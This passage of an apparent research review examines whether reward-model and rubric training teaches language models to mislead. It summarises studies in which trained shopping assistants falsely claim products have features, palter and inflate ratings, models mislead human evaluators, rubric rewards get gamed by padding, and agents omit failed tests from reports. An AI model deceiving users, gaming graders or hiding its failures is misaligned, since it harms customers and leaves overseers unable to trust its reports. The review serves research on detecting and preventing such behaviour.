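During PPO training, customers' ratings of the Llama-2 assistant rose while the true scores of their purchases fell. After training, ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true scores averaged −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product that lacked the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to look better than it was, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

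### Selective truth and false claims grew together

In a later paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined how the trained assistants misled people. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A language model, o3-mini, labelled each answer for four features:

- **Paltering:** true statements that leave out essential context.
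- **Unverified claims:** confident assertions without evidence.
- **Empty rhetoric:** fluent language with no substance.
- **Weasel words:** vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.

All four became more common after training. To estimate the harm from each, Liang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the customers' true scores:

Y = β₀ + β_E E + β_W W + β_P P + β_U U + error

Y is the true score. E, W, P and U are 1 if the answer contains empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Each β is the expected change in the customer's score when its feature is present and the other three stay the same.

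| Feature | Increase in frequency | Effect on score before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |

Paltering increased slightly more than unverified claims, and its estimated harm rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from unverified claims did not change significantly. These are the figures most favourable to the argument about omission, but the regression does not control for which products were on offer. If an assistant palters mostly when no product is suitable, part of the estimated harm comes from the lack of a suitable product, which limits the best possible score to 0.

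In the paper's main example of paltering, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three models have one, and the cheaper of those costs $302. The third model costs $268, and its filter type is unspecified. Before training, the assistant named the two suitable models and recommended the one at $302. After training, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being corded and bagless. It did not mention that this model's filter type was unknown or that the $302 model had a HEPA filter.

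This resembles the agent that reports three passed tests and omits two failures. But the assistant also invented a claim, calling the $268 model a popular choice among customers when nothing in its product information supported that.

### What happened when the honest answer was no

Liang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, which did not depend on recognising paltering. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and set the required feature to present, absent or unspecified. A language model then classified what the assistant claimed about that feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B when the feature was absent:

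| The assistant's claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Uncertain or unspecified | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| The product lacks the feature | 61.9% | 25.8% |

The share of answers in the middle row shrank by three quarters and truthful denials fell by more than half, while false claims replaced both. This suggests that training did not mainly teach the assistant to keep quiet about bad news, since answers that avoid the question would presumably be counted in the middle row and make it grow. The results for Llama-2-7B were similar, with false claims rising from 18.8% to 70.9%. When the feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8B's positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

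The customer's question may explain part of this. A customer who asks whether a television has 8K resolution will notice if the assistant does not answer. Drawbacks that nobody asks about, such as the weight of a vacuum cleaner, are easier to leave out, and this test did not count them. The grader was also no better at detecting false claims than omissions. A grader with access to the source, like most that Fox and colleagues tested, would discourage falsehoods more than this one did, so omission might become the easier way to score highly.

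The trained assistants had not simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues asked each model separately whether a product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its explicit claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training, which means the assistants' claims depended less on information they still had.

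The evidence on paltering itself is weaker, because it depends on o3-mini's labels and people rarely agree about what counts as paltering. Liang and colleagues asked ten participants to judge each of 30 answers. Agreement on paltering was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels matched the participants' majority in 70% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the participants agreed. But the participants saw only the conversation, so they could not know what the assistant had left out. The 30 answers also came from scenarios other than the shop.

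### Feedback after the outcome

The first of the two papers also tested a remedy, asking for feedback after the customer has seen the result of the purchase. Liang and colleagues call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the customer chooses, a language model simulates the outcome, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution. The customer then compares the stores with this outcome in mind.

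An immediate rating depends on the benefit the customer expects, which the assistant can raise by exaggerating. If the feedback is based on the simulated outcome instead, exaggerating can still change what the customer buys, but the feedback will reflect whether the product was suitable, regardless of how the assistant described it.

The table compares the two kinds of feedback for Llama-2-7B. Here the customer learned only about the product it had bought.

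| Method | Feedback | Average rating | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The simulation did not have to be very good, since the true score after PPO was still 0.12 when the much smaller Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The initial ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Like the simulated customer, people had difficulty telling the two assistants apart from the conversation alone. Once they knew the outcome, they rated the first version 2.65 and the second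 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

Some consequences take time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far a comparison of two policies can be wrong if the evaluator sees only the first N steps of what follows:

error ≤ γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible at a single step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit on the error is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50, so the error becomes small if the evaluator waits long enough. But the limit covers only delayed consequences, and an omission can also have consequences that the evaluator never sees.

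In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and option C costs $584 but its racks are unspecified. The assistant trained on immediate feedback wrongly claimed that C had adjustable racks. The one trained with hindsight recommended A as the only suitable option and left out B. The customer bought A and got the racks, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain. The recommendation's true score was 770/950, or 0.81, because the customer paid $180 more than necessary.

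Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method when the customer learns nothing about the other products. They also tested a version that revealed everything, which aligned ratings with true scores. In the five-test example, hindsight would penalise the agent if the user later saw the repair fail, but not for a failed test whose consequences the user never encountered.

### Evaluators who had the source

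*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training can also lead models to mislead people who, unlike the customers in the shop, can check the facts. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

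Wen and colleagues trained language models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they used the scores of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the language models for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how evaluators usually checked programs.

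| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Reduced effort does not explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flaws in the reward were probably responsible.

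Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to find out how the outputs misled people. Some arguments quoted fragments of the passage that appeared to support a wrong answer, and evaluators found this difficult to detect even with the passage in front of them. This is the kind of selective evidence at issue here, but they illustrated it with individual cases and did not count how often it occurred before and after training. Other arguments invented statistics or contained subtle logical errors, and the programs became harder to read.

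The increase in accepted errors therefore cannot be attributed to selective quotation. The quotations also supported a wrong answer, so the output contained a false statement, whereas every statement in the five-test example is true.

### What carries over to new questions

The shopping experiments offer some support for premise 4, that the habit carries over to new prompts. Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistant on 2,400 other scenarios, in which it took on 100 roles such as car salesperson or financial adviser. Paltering was 7.9% more frequent than before training. On political questions the increase was 4.1%. Both increases were much smaller than the 57.8% increase in the shopping experiments.

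Yue and Vance studied what determines whether a lesson learned in training generalizes, using 814 training runs with two policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one Qwen model and one Llama model. The policy answers a factual question or writes "I don't know". It gets 1 if the grader accepts the answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each run trains the policy on 750 questions and tests it on others.

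A policy that learns which individual wrong answers a grader accepts gains almost no advantage on new questions. In one set of runs, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a calculation the policy could not predict. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's remaining wrong answers on the training questions, so the policy had memorised which errors earned a reward. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of wrong answers, as expected by chance.

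Rejecting most answers to one kind of question had a very different effect. The training set contained 12 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the Llama policy answered correctly. A strict grader rejected 11 of these answers, though it did not judge them to be wrong. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had raised the threshold for accepting an answer to about 0.98 to teach the policy caution. After training, the policy answered "I don't know" to 98% of questions about the 187 other former-state capitals it had known. It still answered almost all questions about present-day countries.

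To test whether those 12 verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance took another grader's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the 12 answers.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama withheld | Former-state capitals Qwen withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The capitals in the last two columns did not appear in training. With a more lenient grader, the share that Llama withheld rose from 5% when none of the 12 answers were rejected to 90% when all of them were.

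The policies could still name the capitals they withheld. When Yue and Vance prevented the Llama policy from writing "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had been withholding. Across four strict graders, it also declined to answer for 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own grader would have accepted.

Yue and Vance put different errors on one scale by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions. A value of 0 means nothing carried over, and 1 means the full effect did.

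| What the grader did | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen unpredictably | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other graders rejected | 0.09 |
| Rejected right answers, as strict language-model graders do | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected right answers on planted kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A penalty for reporting failures could carry over well to new cases, since failures are easy to recognise, but graders would have to apply it fairly consistently. Refusals on new questions of one kind rose by 39 percentage points when Yue and Vance's grader rejected 80% of the right answers of that kind, but by only 10 points when it rejected 50%. A grader that occasionally marks down an admitted failure might therefore teach a much weaker habit of leaving failures out than one that usually does.

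### Why this is not hiding unfavourable evidence

In the capitals experiment, training makes the policy withhold information it has. The incentive is the same as under the naive grader in the earlier worked example, with "I don't know" in place of silence.

The withheld answers were not unfavourable, though. Answering that Belgrade was the capital of Yugoslavia would have been correct and would not have reflected badly on the policy's work. The policy withheld this answer because the grader had wrongly rejected similar ones. A report of a failed repair, by contrast, may deserve a low score.

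"I don't know" is false in these cases, but it also shows readers that an answer is missing, so they can look elsewhere, whereas a selective test report gives no sign that anything was left out. The grader in the capitals experiment also did not overlook an omission, because the rules assigned a fixed reward to "I don't know". The experiment therefore supports premise 4 but does not test premise 1.

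Overall figures can hide this kind of withholding. Policies trained with strict graders withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while policies whose right answers were rejected at random withheld 26.6 when they said "I don't know" equally often. Only a breakdown by kind of question reveals the missing category. Similarly, an agent might leave out more failures and include more successes without its reports getting shorter.

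It is uncertain how far the findings apply to longer texts. Yue and Vance began work on open-ended requests but trained no policy on them. The graders' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so the task could not test the idea. All their main runs also included a penalty that kept the policy close to its original behaviour.

### Counting what a policy leaves out

None of these experiments directly tested the argument by counting the unfavourable facts a policy leaves out before and after training on a language-model grader's scores. Liang and colleagues counted answers that a model labelled as paltering, Wen and colleagues measured errors by human evaluators, and Yue and Vance counted refusals.

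*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) includes a count of omissions after training. In this study, a policy writes a record of what a chest X-ray shows, covering a checklist of 12 findings, and a language-model grader uses the record to check sentences in a radiology report. When the researchers noticed that the trained policy's records were leaving findings out, they repeated the training with a new reward:

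reward = content reward − 0.25 × share of the 12 findings left out

In training that deducted reward for omitted findings, the reward could not fall below zero. Every record written after this training listed all 12 findings, about 1.95 more on average than records from matching runs without the deduction. Leaving out two findings would have lowered the reward by only about 0.04, so a small deduction was enough to remove the omissions.

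This shows that training can leave a policy with a tendency to omit findings and that a simple count can correct it. But the figure of 1.95 covers all the findings on the checklist and compares two training methods rather than a policy before and after training, so it does not establish that training made the policy leave out unfavourable findings in particular. The deduction also relies on a list of what each record must contain, which the test program could supply for a report on software tests.

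*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) tracked how often models disclosed their own failures during reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes. After 600 steps, the disclosure rate in five runs with 7-billion-parameter models ranged from 0% to 91.8%. Three runs with another model of that size ended after 1,200 steps at 87.3%, 0% and 55.5%. Admissions can therefore disappear even when the reward does not depend on them, so a single run in which they disappeared would be weak evidence about the grader's effect. Anyone comparing the number of admissions before and after training will need several runs.

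The measured rate of disclosure also depends on how it is counted. In three runs with a smaller model, the study's main detector found disclosure in 0% to 3.9% of outputs after 600 steps, while its broadest detector found it in 10.3% to 21.5%. Some of the apparent loss came from changes in wording, since a model might still report failures in terms that a narrow detector misses. An accurate count of omissions would have to check whether the report conveys each known failure in any wording.

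## Why do some graders produce fuller answers instead?

Training on a grader's scores often makes answers longer and more thorough, the opposite of what we would expect if it rewarded omission. The strongest evidence comes from training with rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions, the average answer grew to between 1.6 and 4.1 times its original length. Judges found the answers more complete, although they were worse in most other ways.

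### A weak grader and a strong one

The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that an answer satisfied, as in the training by Gunjal and colleagues. The formula also allows negative weights for faults, but these rubrics had none. The four main runs started from the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and differed only in subject and grader. Both graders were compared with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both.

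Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the policy gained credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected four of them, the rate would be 40%.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
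| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a criterion. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points with the weak medical grader. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

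### When a good grader still favours worse answers

The strong grader applied the rubric much as the panel did, yet training on its scores still made the medical answers worse overall. With the rubric in front of them, the panel's judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, without the rubric:

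| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the overall decline, because judges were supposed to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that was fully accurate. But that instruction cannot explain why completeness rose.

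Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that answers get fuller because the rubrics mostly reward adding content. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which reward including something, and only 8.6% was on criteria about errors or unwanted content. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, but its rate on the criteria about errors or unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

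When answers to the same prompt got longer during training, they tended to satisfy more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but no more of the others. This is only a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

A reward can cause padding even when there is no language-model grader to fool. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a policy learned to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward, calculated by a program, gave credit for necessary calls but did not penalise others. The policy made an average of 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats, when 3.15 would have been enough. In 97% of attempts, it used up its allowance of calls without answering. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls reduced the average to about three.

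A criterion for reporting failed tests would encourage candour if the grader applied it correctly, which is a difficulty for the argument that training against graders rewards omission.

### Credit for missing content

However, graders sometimes misapply such criteria. From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They used one language model to describe the reason for each error and another to sort the descriptions.

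| What the grader accepted | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| An answer that met only part of the criterion | 36.0% |
| Content that the answer implied or left unstated | 34.6% |
| A related idea, or a mention of the general topic | 29.4% |

In the first two groups, about 71% of the total, the grader gave credit for something that was wholly or partly missing. The most common single error, at 32.9%, was to accept an answer that met only one of two joint requirements. In another 16.6% of cases, the main claim was present but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. If a rubric required an agent's report to state which tests passed and which failed, a grader that made the most common error would give full credit to a report that listed only the passes.

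This supports premise 1, that graders do not notice what is missing, and it comes from real training runs rather than constructed tests. The weak grader also made about seven times as many errors as the other, but in nearly the same mix, so a better grader reduces the problem but leaves the same kinds of error.

But the mix of error types also barely changed during training. If the policy had increasingly specialised in leaving out half of what a criterion required, that error should have become a larger share of the total. The missing content was whatever the rubric required, which was not necessarily unfavourable. In some cases the policy may never have learned it, so its absence would not count as an omission in the sense used here.

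### Losing the key advice and gaining a term

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how much a grader deducts when an important statement is removed from an answer. Before any training, the researchers edited the policy's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 |
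| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the key recommendation changed the score no more than rewording the answer did. If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key recommendation but names one extra item would score 6.4 points higher than the original.

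The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on this reward. Its coverage of the rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, test whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular patient.

The answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the text not bury the referral. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The most important advice may still be in the answer, but a worried parent could easily miss it. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so these results do not directly show how doctors would have rated the answers.

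While Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a missed emergency by adding a reminder to drink water. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they produced a reward:

| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
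|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a limit that made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only for meeting a whole group | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss. Both explanations remain possible, because no way of combining criteria can give credit for a fact that none of them mentions.

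The researchers' own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group of criteria and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. ProRubric scored 36.8, about the same as the single overall score. Even with ProRubric, deleting the key recommendation from a medical answer lowered its score by only 2.2 points.

On similar measures for other subjects, training on the weighted sum lowered the score by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

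### Rewards that favour saying less

Rubric rewards mainly measure coverage, how much of the desired content an answer includes. Rewards for factual accuracy usually measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. A policy can raise its precision by leaving out its less certain claims. Suppose the grader gives five of an answer's claims a 95% probability of being true and the other five 60%. The average is 77.5%, and dropping the five weaker claims raises it to 95%.

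*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of reward using a 14-billion-parameter policy. One reward measured how much of a checklist an answer covered and how accurately it did so. The checklist for each question contained facts that the original model had stated in sampled answers and that a Wikipedia search supported. The other reward was the average probability, estimated by a reward model, that each claim in the answer was true. The paper tested both on LongWiki, which requires long factual answers, and calculated recall as the number of supported facts divided by 32, capped at 1.

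| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Both | 0.681 | 0.552 |

The truthfulness reward cut recall by 44%, so training on a grader's scores can make a policy leave out true facts that it used to state. But on two other tests, recall under the same reward was slightly higher than before training.

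The policy also had a reason to drop uncertain claims, whether or not they were unfavourable. An agent that has just read its test log can be sure that two tests failed. Reporting the failures accurately would not lower the precision of its report and might raise it, so a reward for precision alone gives the agent no reason to hide them.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that rewarding precision shortens answers, but their own comparison shows a different problem. Their reward has three parts:

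reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a grader prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that a web search supports. The first part measures precision, the second measures detail and the third measures relevance, and λ and μ are weights. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these parts and averaged the results over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

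| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the precision reward alone, answers contained more supported facts than before. The added 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that it makes the reward rise with the number of claims when precision stays the same. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 and an answer with ten scores 10/11. Selecting for precision did reduce detail before reinforcement learning, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each question. This cut the number of supported facts from 23.5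 to 17.5.

Win rates also fell because the model had learned to include true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and filled the rest of a long, detailed answer with correct facts about immigration law.

Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the same kind of reward and found such irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. The reward increased with the number of these claims. But this run used only a tenth of the original training and did not reproduce the original gains, so it may not show what full training would do.

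In tests of four other methods of improving factual accuracy, the effect on length depended on the reward. With FAITH, which uses training examples and a reward designed for short answers, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 27.6 to 0.6. With KnowRL, it rose to 29.8, and a smaller share of the claims had support.

Information can also drop out because it has too little effect on the score. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained to summarise data about users. Its reward was the probability that a second model, given the summary, assigned to the correct prediction. The summaries concentrated on users' activities, which affected the prediction most, and included little from other sources. The researchers call this a "selection effect", though they observed it by reading examples and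 did not measure it.

### Rewarding coverage and precision together

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, designed a reward called FORK to keep the coverage of a rubric without the padding. A language model divides the answer into units of about one sentence. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the sentences that help to meet it share equally. If four sentences repeat the same fact, each gets a quarter of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and recall is the usual weighted share of the rubric. The reward combines them:

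reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

In the Fβ score, a β above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. Because the score is a weighted harmonic mean, high recall cannot make up for very low precision.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same policy as Mahmoud and colleagues on the same medical questions. The table compares FORK with ordinary rubric coverage and two other methods, OnlineRubrics and a preference reward. OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training by comparing the policy's current answers with its original ones. The preference reward depends only on whether a grader prefers the new answer to the original policy's answer.

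| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The win rates are how often GPT-5.4, without the rubric, preferred an answer to the original policy's. With β at 1.25, FORK matched the coverage reward's recall (35.8%) with answers less than half as long. In one example, the policy trained only on coverage answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off with "Stay well!", then started answering again more than once.

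GPT-5.4 was given the same instructions as the judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, and those instructions may favour shorter answers. With different instructions, FORK's win rate was even higher, at 84.8%. On science questions, FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5% but lost some coverage. On ResearchQA, a separate science test, FORK's recall was 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for the coverage reward.

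Simply adding criteria against padding and errors did not work. Ryu and colleagues added two such criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, but the win rate was only 4.3%. This fits the explanation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, since a policy could lose credit on these two criteria and make it up on the others.

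FORK could, however, discourage candour when the rubric does not cover it. With β at 1, a report of eight sentences, all necessary and correct, that earns 85% of the rubric's weight has a reward of 0.92. If the report adds two accurate sentences about failed tests and no criterion concerns failures, those sentences earn little or no credit and will probably count as unnecessary. Precision then drops to 0.8 and the reward to 0.82, whereas a coverage reward would stay at 0.85. If a criterion does require the failures, the two sentences count as necessary and including them raises recall. Ryu and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from defining necessity by the rubric.

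### How an answer can be both padded and selective

Together, these experiments suggest that policies trained with rubric rewards learn to add content that the rubric lists, and that they get little or no reward for unfavourable content it does not list. Their answers can therefore grow longer and still leave out unfavourable evidence.

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to describing the tests, 0.7 to explaining the repair and 0.3 to suggesting further checks. A short report that describes all five tests and explains the repair scores 0.85. A longer report that describes only the three tests that passed, explains the repair and suggests further checks scores 1.0 if the grader gives full credit for the partial description. If these two reports form a GRPO group, the update favours the longer one. The longer report would still score 1.0 if it described all five tests. The higher reward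 therefore comes from the extra content, not the omission, so omission becomes more common only if it happens to occur alongside the extra content.

The first part of the rule has good experimental support. Mahmoud and colleagues measured large increases in presence-based content after training, as did Ryu and colleagues.

The second part is mostly an inference. The nearest measurement is that an answer lost 0.9 points when its key recommendation was removed, but a recommendation is not bad news about the policy's own work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains evidence against a strict version of the rule. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science. Such material may satisfy broadly worded criteria or earn credit from a lenient grader. Adding a plain account of a failed test might also raise the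 reward, but none of these studies tried it.

Among observed cases, the medical answers that grew to four times their original length and made the important decision hard to find come closest to being both padded and selective. Nobody has counted how many unfavourable facts such answers leave out.

A length limit could reward leaving out unfavourable evidence even when the grader doesn't penalise it. Ryu and colleagues allowed 2,000 tokens in training, or roughly 9,000 characters of English. After training on coverage, answers averaged 9,195 characters, so many were probably close to the limit. At that point, a sentence about a failed test takes the place of one that could earn credit, so including it lowers the score. This would have the same effect as premise 2, that stating unfavourable facts lowers the score.

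More complete rubrics would help, but models also leave out valid items when they write answer keys, and nobody can list in advance which tests will fail. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot rely on a template. That may reduce padding, but it cannot give credit for reporting a failure that is not in the full rubric.

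## Is this separate from general grader weakness?

Graders' difficulty detecting omissions is partly separate from their other weaknesses. Some changes in method make a grader better at detecting omissions but worse at detecting false statements, which would not happen if graders differed only in overall accuracy. However, no experiment has shown that training on a grader's scores specifically increases omissions, and a grader's access to the record often matters more than its ability.

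One of three explanations for why graders miss omissions is that omission is a distinct problem, because finding a gap takes a different procedure from checking a statement. Fox and colleagues and Fu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about detection. Chen and colleagues, who studied model-written answer keys, concluded that models judge single items far better than they list all the items that belong. None of them tested whether training teaches a policy to leave out unfavourable evidence.

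Another explanation is that omission is one result of inaccurate grading, so better graders would reduce it along with every other error. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger grader made far fewer errors than their weaker one, with the types of error in nearly the same proportions. Gao and colleagues reduced overoptimization by making reward models larger and training them on more data. These findings fit the explanation, although neither study compared omissions with false statements.

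The problem may also lie in the grader's inputs or instructions rather than its judgement. Lang and colleagues' theory concerns evaluators who see only part of the work, and Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that what a grader saw mattered more than which model did the grading. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even a grader that applied a rubric well could favour worse answers.

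All three explanations could be right in different cases. Four tests help to tell them apart.

### Do omissions and false statements come apart?

In the experiments on clinical notes, ordinary graders detected false statements much better than omissions, while graders that checked a list of facts detected omissions better. With each of the 21 prompts that an optimiser produced in its first run, the grader also detected false statements better than omissions, by 15 to 49 percentage points.

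Prompting a grader to look for omissions may make it worse at detecting false statements. Fox and colleagues wrote a prompt with eight worked examples, all about omissions. Its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.639, about the same as the best of their eight basic designs (0.634). On false statements it scored 0.754, lower than any of the basic designs.

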